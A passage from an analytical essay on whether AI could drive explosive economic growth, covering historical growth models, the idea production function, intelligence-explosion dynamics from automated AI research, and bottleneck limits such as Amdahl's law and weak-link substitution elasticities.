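Garfinkel concludes that growth certainly rose in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution, but that a one-time transition explains this at least as well as a trend running since the first farmers. When he fitted the growth equation to population up to 1700 only, his range for B was roughly −0.2 to 0.5, which includes zero, the value for plain exponential growth. He also thinks that Kremer exaggerates the role of invention in early growth, and notes that the model may not predict hyperbolic growth if a key parameter is estimated from recent data. If land accounts for a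 third of output, a 1% improvement in technology feeds 3% more people in Kremer's model, so growth accelerates only if β is below 3. Bloom and colleagues found a β slightly above 3 for the US economy, though a figure from modern laboratories may not apply to ancient farmers.

In a comment on Garfinkel's post, the AI researcher Paul Christiano agreed that the data for the year 1 are too noisy to show acceleration. But he said that the growth rate kept rising after 1500, when the data are best, and that separate exponentials fit this period very badly. Garfinkel answered that a transition lasting a few centuries needn't look like a clean switch between two exponentials. Potatoes and maize from the Americas also gave the rest of the world a one-off boost.

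In his reply to Garfinkel, Roodman accepts that accelerations may come in episodes and gives significant weight to the possibility that they are all in the past. But he objects that Garfinkel mostly tests whether B is 1, when any B above 0 leads to infinite output. He also argues that episodic acceleration gives no more reason to expect steady growth than a smooth curve does. If each of Hanson's modes is about a hundred times faster than the last, continuing the series also leads to a singularity.

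That last point is right only if more growth modes follow, and two or three earlier jumps are weak evidence for another. If the Industrial Revolution was a single break, as Garfinkel thinks it may have been, history gives little reason to expect explosive growth (30% a year or more), though it doesn't rule it out. Coefficient Giving's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, which presents Tom Davidson's work, argues that even someone who trusts none of the models should give some probability to growth speeding up greatly again, because it has done so before.

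### From the long record to AI

Davidson gives Roodman's dates little weight. Roodman's model puts the median date for 30% growth at 2043, but it infers the growth rate mainly from the size of the economy, so its median forecast for 2020 was already 7%, about twice the recent average. With a B of 0.55, the formula for the time left gives infinite output after 26 years if growth in 2020 is 7%, close to Roodman's 2047, and after 52 years if it is 3.5%. When Davidson adjusted the model to start at 3.5%, the median date for 30% growth moved to about 2075. Starting at 2%, which is closer to growth in the richest countries, moved it to around 2110 or later.

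His more basic objection is that the model depends on a loop in which extra output produces extra people, and that loop no longer works. For today's economy, he trusts models like the idea production function more, in which growth gradually slows once population levels off. He would switch to Roodman's model if extra output began to produce extra people again, or a substitute for them.

AI could be that substitute. At present, a richer economy spends more on research, but wages also rise, and the number of people who could become researchers hardly grows. If AI systems could do researchers' work, companies could use extra output to build more chips and run more of these systems, and the extra research would raise output further. A tool that only doubled the productivity of today's researchers would speed up growth temporarily, because it would not restore this feedback loop. If AI could replace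 people throughout the economy, not just in research, a 1% improvement in technology would again raise output by about 10% in Roodman's illustration, well above the increase needed when β is 4.

The historical evidence supports only part of this argument. Growth did rise enormously between the Middle Ages and the twentieth century, and it stopped rising as people began to have smaller families. Kremer's comparison of isolated societies is some evidence that larger populations produced more ideas. The claim that AI could take the place of those extra people is theoretical, and it depends on how much it costs to run an AI researcher, whether its research runs into diminishing returns sooner than people's does, and how much work people are willing to hand over. No one can infer from the long-run data when such AI will arrive, because Roodman's date of 2047 comes from a model that assumes the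 loop never broke.

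## How automating research could raise the growth rate

AI could restart the old loop between population and ideas, because companies can build computers much faster than families can raise researchers. How far growth would speed up depends on how quickly research effort grows and on what makes it grow. The idea production function helps with both questions:

growth rate of A = α × S^λ × A^(−β)

Here A is technology, S is research effort, λ is the effect of adding researchers, and β is the growing difficulty of progress. AI that can do a researcher's work adds to S just as a person does.

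### When effort grows for outside reasons

Suppose AI companies buy more computing power every year only because investors keep giving them money, so research effort grows at a constant rate g_S. The growth rate of technology then settles at λ × g_S / β. For the US economy, with λ set to 1, β at 3.4 and effort growing 4.3% a year, technology grows about 1.3% a year. If AI raised the growth of effort to 25% a year, technology would eventually grow 25 / 3.4 = 7.4% a year and double in about 10 years instead of 54.

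Solving the equation gives growth of 3.1% after five years, 5.3% after ten and 7.1% after twenty. Growth then levels off at 7.4% for as long as effort keeps growing by 25% a year. If companies stopped expanding their computing power, growth would gradually fall.

### When effort grows with technology

AI research can also improve the AI that does the research. Suppose a company has enough chips to run 1,000 AI researchers, and they find a way to run the same AI with half the computation. The company can now run 2,000 of them on the same chips. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, writes this as S = C × A, where C is computing power and A is the efficiency of the AI software. If C stays constant, the equation becomes

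growth rate of A = constant × A^(λ−β)

If λ is larger than β, growth speeds up as the software improves, because each improvement adds more research effort than it takes to offset the growing difficulty. If λ is smaller than β, growth slows. Each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ−β). The table shows what happens if λ is 1 and the first doubling takes 12 months.

| | λ/β = 2 (β = 0.5) | λ/β = 1 (β = 1) | λ/β = 0.5 (β = 2) |
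|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second doubling | 8.5 months | 12 months | 24 months |
| Third doubling | 6 months | 12 months | 48 months |
| Fourth doubling | 4.2 months | 12 months | 96 months |
| Time until A is infinite | 41 months | never | never |

The ratio λ/β determines whether growth speeds up but not how quickly, so forecasters can't date the doublings from the ratio alone. If λ were 0.5 and β 0.25, the ratio would still be 2, but the second doubling would take 10.1 months instead of 8.5.

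Bloom and colleagues found values of β both above and below this threshold. If research effort grew in step with the technology, a technology with the β of computer chips, 0.2, would improve faster and faster, while one with the β of the whole US economy would take more than five times as long for each doubling as for the last. Neither figure measures progress in AI software.

### Why growth needn't become infinite

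The 41 months in the table are based on the assumption that improvements feed back into research instantly. Ord points out that each pass through the loop takes time, because someone has to develop an improvement and then train or modify the next model before that model can help with research. He calls the time each pass takes the generation time.

In a simple model, the delay between AI generations keeps capability finite. Suppose an AI starts with a capability of 1, and each generation adds the square of the current level. Capability then goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42 and 1,806. If each generation takes three months, the AI is 1,806 times as capable after a year. In the continuous version of the same rule, which has no delay, capability becomes infinite within three months.

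Capability can become infinite at a finite date only if the generation time shrinks towards zero fast enough. Ord describes an old model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff in which this happens. Digital researchers take two years to double the speed of computers. They then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year and the one after that six months, and speed becomes infinite after four years. It is very unlikely that anyone could keep shortening the generation time like this, so Ord expects any period of accelerating growth to end when that time stops falling.

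This makes predictions of a literal singularity less credible, but it does little to rule out a few years of very fast progress. Ord also notes that models like the one in the table describe an increase in the number of AI researchers, not in their intelligence. He treats these models as something of a lower bound, because AI could also work on making itself more intelligent.

### A century of progress in a decade

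MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, think it likely that advanced AI will drive a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years. They illustrate the pace by squeezing the last hundred years into the decade after 1925. People would first fly nonstop across the Pacific in late 1925 and walk on the moon in mid-1929. Their argument has five steps:

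1. Research effort worldwide currently grows by less than 5% a year.
2. The total cognitive work of AI systems grows more than 500 times as fast as that of people.
3. This will probably remain true until AI surpasses human abilities, and beyond.
4. Once AI does about as much cognitive work as people, the combined total will therefore grow enormously faster than before.
5. More research effort makes technology improve faster, enough to fit a century of progress into a decade.

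If human effort grows by 5% a year and AI's total work grows 500 times as fast, AI's work grows by 2,500% a year, so it multiplies by 26 every year. In the table, AI starts out doing one ten-thousandth as much research as people, and the total is the sum of the two.

| Year | Human effort | AI effort | Total | Growth of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0.01 | 100 | – |
| 1 | 105 | 0.3 | 105 | 5% |
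| 2 | 110 | 7 | 117 | 11% |
| 3 | 116 | 176 | 292 | 149% |
| 4 | 122 | 4,570 | 4,691 | 1,509% |

If AI goes from making almost no difference to research in one year to doing nearly all of it about three years later, the lack of a visible effect in today's growth statistics is weak evidence about what will happen a few years from now.

The evidence for the second step comes from trends in how companies build AI. The computing power used for the largest training runs has grown about 4.5-fold a year since 2010. Better algorithms reduce the computation needed for a given performance about threefold a year, and improvements made after the main training run add perhaps another factor of three, according to an informal estimate by Anthropic. MacAskill and Moorhouse put the combined growth at more than 30-fold a year. The growth in computing power is also uncertain, with a plausible range of 1.5-fold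 to 11.8-fold a year for 2022 to 2024. Part of the combined growth comes from higher spending, which can't keep rising at this pace indefinitely.

### Whether AI and human effort add up

The most doubtful step is adding AI's work to people's work as if both came in the same units. Computers have done far more arithmetic than all of humanity for decades, and the amount keeps growing quickly. Research effort hasn't grown nearly as fast, because arithmetic is only one part of research and people still had to do the rest. Similarly, if an AI can't design a good experiment, running more copies of it will not make up for that.

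The addition is valid only if AI can do essentially all of a researcher's job. MacAskill and Moorhouse do argue for this, since their third step extends the trend past the point where AI surpasses people. Before that point, however, a 26-fold increase in AI's work doesn't produce a 26-fold increase in the AI part of research effort. Tasks that AI can't speed up could hold back the total for much longer than the table suggests.

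A second problem is that researchers who can replace each other may still get in each other's way. The standard equation assumes that doubling the number of researchers always speeds up progress by the same proportion, whether there are a thousand or a billion. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* calls this implausible, because extra researchers help only if they can divide the work into useful tasks, do them at the same time and combine the results. The paper still says that automating research will probably produce a technological explosion.

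To make technology improve ten times as fast, research effort has to rise 10-fold if λ is 1, 100-fold if it is 0.5, and 10,000-fold if it is 0.25. AI effort that grows 26-fold a year would exceed even a 10,000-fold increase within three years of matching human effort. But if λ falls towards zero as the number of researchers rises, no amount of extra effort may be enough.

Growing difficulty is a smaller obstacle to this argument. To make a century of normal progress in a decade, the US economy would need technology growth of about 13% a year instead of 1.3%. With λ at 1 and β at 3.4, research effort would have to jump to 10 times its normal level at the start of the decade and then grow by a continuously compounded 44% a year, rising about another 80-fold by the end. The whole 800-fold rise would take just over two years at the growth rate in MacAskill and Moorhouse's second step.

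Their conclusion therefore doesn't require λ to exceed β. A century of progress in a decade could happen even if AI research never sustained itself, provided companies kept adding computing power and AI could replace researchers.

### When several feedback loops combine

Feedback loops in different fields can sustain themselves together even if each is too weak to do so alone. Suppose the number of AI researchers that a company can afford depends on the efficiency of its software and on how much computing power a dollar buys, and that λ/β is 0.7 for software and 0.6 for chips. If research effort rises by 10%, software eventually gets about 7% better and chips about 6% better. Either improvement alone would increase the number of AI researchers by less than 10%, so the gains would shrink with each round. Together they increase it by about 13%, so the gains grow.

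*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) presents a general model with two feedback loops. In the technological loop, research and automation in one sector make research in other sectors more productive. In the economic loop, higher output pays for more research. In the model, growth keeps accelerating if the two loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

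In one simulation based on trends in AI progress, AI fully automates software research, while other sectors reach only 5% automation. The model produces a singularity within six years. This suggests that AI could set off runaway growth while people still did most of the work outside software.

But the model's six years start when software research is fully automated, and they don't predict when that will happen. The paper describes its simulation as simple, and the simulation relies on trends that are only a few years old and partly reflect rising spending. If Ord is right about generation times, real growth would also fall behind the model well before the singularity. I put more weight on the general finding that loops reinforce each other than on the six-year figure.

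Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives rough odds that each loop could sustain accelerating AI progress by itself:

- about 50% for better software
- about 65% for better chip technology
- about 80% for producing more chips

These are judgments rather than measurements. They also don't independently support the simulation, because the piece draws on mathematical work by Halperin and Houlden, who both co-wrote the later paper.

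In a review, Trammell and Korinek put less emphasis on research. They find that if machines could do all the work of production, including making more machines, growth would rise dramatically even without automated research. Automating research would speed up this increase but might not produce it on its own.

### Three routes to 30% growth

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, ask whether AI could make world output grow by 30% a year or more. Davidson and colleagues instead call growth explosive if its rate keeps rising, however low it starts. Steady growth of 35% a year would therefore count as explosive only for Erdil and Besiroglu. Their three arguments lead to different kinds of acceleration.

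The first argument leads to growth that keeps speeding up. If output rises by 1%, the economy can afford 1% more machines and 1% more research. Let k be the percentage by which 1% more machines raises output. The extra research eventually improves technology by λ/β percent. Growth accelerates if

λ/β + k > 1

because each round of growth then pays for a larger one. Erdil and Besiroglu take a λ/β of 0.32 from Bloom and colleagues, so k has to be above 0.68. Today it is probably well below that. If k equals the weight of about 0.38 that the Bureau of Labor Statistics gives to capital, the sum is only 0.70. But if AI could do everything that workers do, "machines" would include the workforce, and doubling them might double output. Then k would be 1 and the sum 1.32.

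Growth could therefore accelerate even though the research loop, with a ratio of 0.32, is far too weak to cause this on its own. This fits Trammell and Korinek's point that automating production matters more than automating research.

The second argument needs no technological progress at all. If a company can buy an AI worker as it buys a machine, the workforce can grow as fast as investment allows. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that output would grow by at least 30% a year if the cost of an AI worker is at most

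$150,000 × s^(10/7)

where s is the share of output that the economy invests. They estimate the cost at about $15,000 by dividing a best guess of the brain's yearly computation by the amount of computation that a dollar bought at the time. An investment share of 20% would then be enough, which is within the normal range for Western countries. If an AI worker cost $60,000 instead, the economy would have to invest more than half of its output. The brain estimate could easily be wrong by more than a factor of four, and the calculation assumes software as efficient as the brain. Growth in this case jumps to a new level and stays there.

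Third, output could surge while AI quickly takes over a large share of tasks. If automation raised output tenfold over eight years, growth would average 33% a year and then might return to normal.

Erdil and Besiroglu review nine counterarguments, including regulation and shortages of land and energy, and put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even. They warn against confidence in this estimate because it extends economic models far beyond the conditions in which they have been tested. Still, they find that many of the counterarguments lack an estimate of how much a given obstacle would slow growth. Such estimates matter because an obstacle that cut growth from 60% a year to 30% would still leave the world economy doubling in less than three years.

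### Models in which effort spreads over more products

All of this assumes that the idea production function is the right description of research. In the rival theory that Bloom and colleagues set out to test, researchers spread out over a growing number of products, and the growth rate depends on the effort per product:

growth rate = α × S / N

where N is the number of products. If 100 researchers work on 10 products and the economy later has 1,000 researchers and 100 products, there are 10 researchers per product in both cases, and growth is the same.

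The effect of AI then depends on N, the number of products. If AI increased research effort tenfold and companies responded by developing ten times as many products, growth would stay the same. If the number of products didn't change, growth would be permanently ten times as high, because research doesn't get harder as it progresses. Under the idea production function, by contrast, a one-time increase in effort raises growth only temporarily.

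The evidence mostly favours the idea production function. Bloom and colleagues found that research productivity fell even for individual products. Erdil and Besiroglu also cite studies in which models where research gets harder fit recent data on output and research better than the alternatives. However, they give some weight to a different view, in which good institutions drive growth. If so, adding AI researchers might raise growth less than any of these equations predict.

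### Why falling research productivity cuts both ways

People who doubt that AI will speed up progress often point out that ideas are getting harder to find, which is a strong objection if a research loop has to sustain itself. The higher β is, the more research effort each improvement has to generate just to keep growth from slowing. With the US economy's β of 3.4 and no help from other loops, the loop would need a λ above 3.4. But λ is normally at most 1, the value at which researchers never duplicate each other's work.

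But a high β also means that growth has depended on adding more and more researchers. Growth held up as the easy ideas ran out because research effort in the United States grew 23-fold, and such an increase is hard to repeat with human researchers. If effort grew by only 1% a year because the population levelled off, the steady rate of technology growth would fall from about 1.3% a year to 0.3%, though AI could supply the missing effort.

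AI could therefore matter a great deal without growth speeding up. If it only made up for the lost growth in human research effort, technology would keep improving by 1.3% a year. Someone comparing growth before and after AI would conclude that it had no effect, even though growth would have been less than a quarter as fast without it.

Fort and colleagues, who found that patents per dollar of research had risen, are more optimistic about the supply of ideas. If they are right and β is low, extra research effort from AI would raise growth more. With effort growing by 25% a year, a β of 1 gives steady growth of 25%, compared with 7.4% for a β of 3.4. Evidence against the decline in research productivity therefore makes rapid AI-driven growth more plausible, unless something other than a shortage of ideas is holding growth back.

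### Whether an intelligence explosion has begun

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, September 2026) defines an intelligence explosion as AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. Its authors are AI researchers and economists, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, and Jack Clark of Anthropic. They conclude that the productivity gains from automating AI research "have not yet reached the threshold" for an explosion, although they think the gains from newer systems are probably getting close.

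Part of their case is the size of the potential workforce. Frontier AI companies employ thousands of researchers. Once AI can do expert-level research and costs about as much to run as today's systems, one leading company's computing power could support the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. Once research is fully automated, efficiency gains at their current pace would multiply this workforce by 100 within months or years. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

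The estimates of diminishing returns, λ/β, come from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who used historical data from three areas of AI research. Their central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9, all above the critical value of 1. If the ratio stayed in this range and nothing else slowed progress, AI would advance ten times as fast as today within about a year and a half of full automation.

Chan and colleagues call the uncertainty in these estimates substantial, and Ho and Whitfill, who published them, titled their paper *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. The estimates also rely on data from a period when people did the research and computing power grew rapidly. If some of the progress credited to extra researchers came from extra computing power, the estimates of λ and the ratio are too high.

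A rough calculation shows why partial automation might not be enough for the loop to sustain itself. If AI and human work can be added together and AI does a quarter of the research, making the AI 1% more efficient raises total effort by only 0.25%, so the loop is a quarter as strong as it would be with full automation. With a λ/β of 1.5, AI would have to do at least two-thirds of the research before the loop could sustain itself. With 1.2 the share is 83%, and with 1.9 it is 53%. AI can still speed up progress below that share, but each gain leads to a smaller one. Earlier loops of the same kind, such as using computers to design better computer chips, never became self-sustaining because people still did most of the work.

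Reaching the required share may take less time than the present level of automation suggests. Chan and colleagues cite tentative extrapolations in which, by mid-2028, AI could complete research projects that take months, and they think full automation within the next few years should be taken seriously. For most of the other obstacles, they have little evidence in either direction. They call the evidence on computing power mixed and have no direct evidence on how much slow processes such as long training runs would hold back progress.

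The paper's warning is more cautious than the prominence of the people behind it might suggest. Olson (2026) reports in *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself* that the researchers consider an intelligence explosion far from certain. They argue for preparing anyway, because an explosion could leave governments little time to react once it had started. The paper's agreement with the economic models is not independent confirmation, since Davidson and Korinek co-wrote both the paper and the model with the six-year singularity.

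Even an intelligence explosion might not produce a century of general technological progress in a decade. Chan and colleagues accept that superhuman AI might not greatly speed up progress in other technologies, because scientific experiments, new supply chains and regulatory approval take time.

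## How bottlenecks limit the effect of automated research

Suppose a research project takes ten years. The scientists spend eight of them reading, planning, calculating and writing, and two running experiments. If AI does everything except the experiments 100 times faster, the eight years shrink to 29 days. The experiments still take two years, so the project finishes 4.8 times as fast as before. In general, if AI speeds up a fraction p of the work by a factor of k, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

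1 / ((1 − p) + p/k)

which here is 1 / (0.2 + 0.008) = 4.8. Computer scientists know this formula as Amdahl's law.

Infinitely fast AI would save only another 29 days and raise the speedup to a factor of 5. Halving the time for experiments instead would raise it to 9.3. To reach the tenfold speedup in Amodei's forecast without faster experiments, AI would have to do 91% of the work rather than 80%.

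### Which slow steps AI could shorten

AI could shorten parts of most slow steps, but some of the waiting has nothing to do with how fast anyone thinks.

| Slow step | What AI might shorten | What would still take time |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments | Simulating some of them and choosing the most informative ones | Growing cells, crops and animals |
| Clinical trials | Finding patients and rejecting weak drugs early | Following patients for five years to see whether a drug prevents strokes over five years |
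| Construction | Design and scheduling | Making and installing equipment, at least until robots can do it |
| Data collection | Getting more out of existing data | Waiting for rare events, such as large earthquakes |
| Approval | Preparing and checking applications | Public hearings and legal waiting periods |

AI could also help without making any single step faster. If it helps companies choose drugs so well that one in five succeeds in trials instead of one in ten, they need half as many trials for each successful drug. Laboratories can also run more experiments at once. Ten teams that each spend two years testing a different idea get ten results in two years, provided there are enough labs, staff and patients. But if each discovery takes two years and depends on the one before, ten discoveries take twenty years however many teams there are. A century of medical progress probably includes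 many such sequences, so Amodei's forecast depends on the length of each step as well as the number of projects.

### Weak links in the economy

*A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) applies similar reasoning to the whole economy. People have about 100 million times as many transistors on their desks as in the 1970s, but they aren't 100 million times as productive, partly because they still have to do tasks such as choosing which hypothesis to test. Jones calls such tasks weak links. In an earlier talk, Jones (2025) credits the economist William Baumol with the underlying point that growth depends on "what is essential and yet hard to improve".

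How much a weak link matters depends on how easily people can replace it with something else. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). If computing gets 1% cheaper relative to labour and firms respond by using 0.5% more computing per hour of labour, σ is 0.5. A common way to combine many tasks into total output is

Y = (Y₁^((σ−1)/σ) + Y₂^((σ−1)/σ) + …)^(σ/(σ−1))

where Y is total output and Y₁, Y₂ and so on are the outputs of the individual tasks. If σ is below 1, every task is essential, and unlimited output of one task leaves total output finite.

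With σ at one half, the exponent (σ − 1)/σ is −1, and the formula becomes 1/Y = 1/Y₁ + 1/Y₂ + …. This is the arithmetic of the research project, in which the times for the different parts add up. Suppose that total output is 1 today, and that the tasks AI will automate account for a share s of its value. If AI multiplies the output of those tasks by k and nothing else changes, then

1/Y = s/k + (1 − s)

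When s is 0.8 and k is 100, Y is again 4.8. As k grows without limit, s/k approaches zero and Y approaches 1 / (1 − s). Software makes up about 2% of the American economy, so unlimited free software would multiply output by 1 / 0.98, an increase of about 2%. Even if output were unlimited for half of all tasks, measured by value, total output would only double.

For other elasticities below 1, output rises by a factor of (1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ)). The table gives the increase in total output for software and for tasks worth a third or half of output.

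| Elasticity σ | Software (2%) | A third of output | Half of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5% | 11% | 19% |
| 0.3 | 0.9% | 19% | 35% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 50% | 100% |
| 0.75 | 6% | 238% | 700% |
| 1 | unlimited | unlimited | unlimited |

Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), a blog post by the managing editor of the journal that published Jones's essay, gives one of Jones's examples. If AI replaced all cognitive labour, and therefore half of the economy's inputs, output would rise by 19%. This matches the table's figure for an elasticity of 0.2.

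These gains are small partly because the calculation leaves the output of all other tasks unchanged. If AI took over half of all tasks, the people and equipment it freed could move to the other half. If they were equally productive there, the output of those tasks would double, and total output would be twice what it would be without the move. At an elasticity of 0.2, output would rise by about 140% instead of 19%. Programmers can't quickly become nurses or electricians, but over a few decades this reallocation could matter more than the automation itself.

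### Where past productivity growth came from

*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) uses a model of this kind to study how automation has affected American growth since 1950. In the model, either people or machines do each task, and a firm switches to machines as soon as they cost no more than people. The switch itself saves nothing, because at that moment both cost the same. If a worker and a machine can each do a job for $100, the job still costs $100 on the day it is automated. But if the machine's cost then falls by 3.6% a year, the job costs about $48 after 20 years.

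Jones and Tonetti therefore divide TFP growth into two parts:

TFP growth = baseline + capital's share of income × (improvement of machines − improvement of people)

The baseline includes people getting better at their tasks and all other sources of growth. The March 2026 draft estimates that it was at most −0.1% a year for American businesses from 1950 to 2023. Over that period, machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people at the tasks each did, and capital received 35% of income. The second part was therefore at least 0.35 × 3.6 ≈ 1.3 percentage points a year, which accounts for all of the 1.2% annual growth in TFP.

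Jones and Tonetti calculate that at least 87% of TFP growth would not have happened if machines had improved just as fast but had only done the tasks they already did in 1950. Those tasks would have become so cheap that further improvements hardly mattered, while people would still have been doing everything else.

The split depends heavily on how many tasks firms automated, which no statistical agency records. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list the essential tasks in each sector and judge how far firms had automated each one by a given year. For American businesses, the automated share rose from 33% in 1950 to 81% in 2023, so machines took over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year. Jones and Tonetti call this measurement "heroic" in their draft. If the true rate was half as high, the minimum gap between how fast machines and people improved falls from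 3.6 points to 0.1, and better machines may explain very little.

The estimates have also changed between drafts. An earlier abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), put the gap at 5 points or more. Princeton (2026), summarising a February talk, reports that automation accounted for around half of past economic growth. The March draft gives 87%, but that figure refers only to TFP.

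### Two scenarios for AI

To make projections, Jones and Tonetti add research to the model. Higher output funds more research, new ideas make machines better, and better machines take over more tasks, including research tasks. They also assume that ideas get harder to find, with β set to 3 in the idea production function, based on work by Bloom and colleagues.

In one scenario, AI continues the pattern of automation since 1950. In the other, which Jones calls "Moore's Law Everywhere", machines across the economy improve as fast as those in the computer industry have. The figures below come from Jones's May 2026 slides, which are newer than the March draft. They compare income per person with a trend of 2% growth a year.

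| Scenario | Growth in 2040 | Income in 2040 | Income later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past pattern continues | 2.3% a year | 4% above trend | 15% above trend in 2060, 38% in 2080 |
| Moore's Law Everywhere | 13% a year | 3.2 times trend | 23.5 times trend in 2050 |

Growth accelerates in both scenarios, but slowly at first, because the last few weak links limit it so much. In the research project, most of the benefit comes near the end, when few tasks are left for people. Raising AI's share of the work from 80% to 90% makes the project 9 times as fast as it was originally, and raising it to 99% makes it 50 times as fast.

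In the March draft, growth in the very long run depends on whether machines can eventually do every task. If they can, growth explodes. If 3% of tasks always need a person, growth eventually falls to the rate at which people get better at those tasks, which Jones and Tonetti assume is 0.5% a year. Income would then be far higher than today but would grow more slowly. If past patterns continue, the two futures look the same for the next 75 years, so people living through those decades could not tell from growth statistics which one they were in.

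The fast scenario's dates are already too early. It starts with growth of 4.7% in 2020, about twice the growth rate of American output per hour since then. If machines across the economy only now started improving at the computer industry's pace, the boom would come later than in the table.

Despite its gradual path, the slow scenario is sensitive to small changes in β. In the March draft, its growth eventually reaches 19% a year. If β were 2.85 instead of 3 and nothing else changed, growth would eventually explode, and nobody knows β precisely enough to tell those values apart. Jones and Tonetti describe their simulations as inherently speculative and the two scenarios as extremes, with reality likely to be a mix of both.

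### Why AI might break the pattern

Past automation was slow partly because each machine could do only a narrow range of tasks. A combine harvester can't drive a taxi, so engineers had to solve each problem separately. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) argues that this changed about a decade ago, when AI systems began to apply what they learned on one task to others. Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect from this change. Bayesian Investor expects robots to do general labour about as well as a typical person by around 2030, and growth of at least 30% by 2040.

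Much of this forecast depends on robots. Jones and Tonetti's examples of tasks that people may keep doing for decades include calming a confused dementia patient at night and rewiring a renovated building. Bayesian Investor thinks that by about 2030 AI will outperform people at whichever of those tasks growth requires, and cites the fast rise in METR's time horizons. But METR mostly tests software work, and progress there doesn't show that robots will learn nursing or wiring at a similar pace. Self-driving cars suggest that progress could be slow, as more than 20 years have passed since the 2005 driverless race that Jones uses as their starting point. They are a single application, though, and an AI that can learn many jobs might not need 20 years for each one.

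The order in which tasks are automated may also change. The March draft assumes that firms tend to automate tasks with high labour costs first, and that research uses the same mix of tasks as everything else. AI could instead automate most of AI research while builders and nurses work much as before, as in Davidson and colleagues' simulation. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey 2026) makes the related criticism that Jones and Tonetti's model has a single stock of ideas that improves all machines, so it can't represent AI research that mainly speeds up further AI research.

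Coey also expects companies to aim their research at the bottlenecks, because removing them would be most profitable. This is plausible, but care and construction have been expensive for decades and remain hard to automate, so the prospect of a large profit is not enough to remove a bottleneck. AI may also make research itself more efficient by helping scientists find and combine earlier work. This would lower β in the idea production function, and the slow scenario is very sensitive to β.

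Coey also proposes adding digital workers, whose number grows with investment in AI. Machines in Jones and Tonetti's model can already multiply through investment, so digital workers would change little unless they could take over the weak links, the tasks that now depend on people. Coey concedes that such extensions are much easier to suggest than to build.

If AI could do all human work, something else would limit growth. Bayesian Investor expects the remaining weak links to be things such as energy, while Conversable Economist mentions land, natural resources, and the time that organisations and governments need to adapt. None of these depends on how fast people get better at their jobs, so Jones and Tonetti's calculations are of little use for estimating how much they would limit growth.

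### How well anyone knows the elasticity

Nobody has measured σ directly for all the tasks in an economy. Jones and Tonetti start from studies of how easily firms replace workers with equipment. One review of many such studies found an average of 0.3, while newer estimates range from 0.4 to 0.7. Jones and Tonetti treat these numbers as an upper limit on σ, because a firm that buys more machines when wages rise is often automating new tasks, which makes substitution look easier than it is within a fixed set of tasks. Their March draft uses 0.3, but according to Bayesian Investor's July account, the paper now uses 0.2.

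Computers' share of business income in the United States has fallen overall as computers have become cheaper, which is further evidence that σ is below 1. The share rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0%. If cheap computing could easily replace other inputs, firms should have bought enough of it to raise its share. If computing becomes ten times cheaper and firms buy only five times as much, they spend half as much on it. However, this evidence comes from conventional computers, and AI may be more flexible.

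Over long periods, people can swap one input for another and can also redesign the work so that it no longer needs a slow step, as when engineers replace some wind-tunnel tests with simulations. Jones and Tonetti's model allows machines to take over tasks but keeps the list of tasks fixed, so it does not cover tasks that become unnecessary. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) considers models in which AI makes capital a better substitute for labour. In those models, an elasticity of substitution estimated from past decades would be too low for the future.

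In the table of gains, automating a third of the economy raises output by 19% when σ is 0.3 and by 238% when σ is 0.75. *GATE* (2025), a model of AI automation, lets users choose how strongly AI and human work depend on each other and how costly it is to build new capacity quickly. Research may have a different elasticity from the rest of the economy. For example, biologists with unlimited analysis might need far fewer experiments, or they might need just as many to check a much longer list of ideas.

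### What evidence could separate the two sides

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) finds that experts disagree mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less about how quickly AI will improve. Experts can accept the same forecast for AI and still expect very different economic growth, so better AI test scores will not settle their disagreement.

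The most direct test of Jones and Tonetti's slow scenario is how fast machines take over the tasks that people still do. At the historical rate of 1.7% a year, machines would take over half of the remaining tasks in about 41 years, compared with about 16 years at the computer industry's rate of 4.2%. The slow scenario would be hard to defend if careful measurements for the late 2020s showed a rate well above 4%, including physical work. It would look much stronger if the rate stayed near 2% even as AI became able to do more and more office tasks.

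Spending and pay provide evidence about the elasticity. If AI gets cheaper and businesses spend a growing share of their money on it, either it replaces other inputs more easily than computers did or it is taking over more tasks. Counting the automated tasks would help distinguish the two. Weak links should also make the remaining human tasks more valuable. There are more radiologists now, and they earn more, than in 2016, when Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training them. Jones's explanation is that radiologists do much more than read scans. If their pay fell because AI had taken over the rest of the job too, that would suggest the weak links were disappearing.

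Bottlenecks already limit the gains from AI in software and publishing, but the slow steps may not stay slow. In the ten-year project, making AI 1,000 times faster than people instead of 100 times would raise the total speedup only from 4.8 to 4.98. Recording how long each stage of a research project takes would test whether the bottlenecks last. If laboratories get much better AI and their projects hardly speed up, the experiments are the bottleneck. If projects keep getting faster, AI must be shortening the experiments or making some of them unnecessary.

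## What AI has changed in research so far

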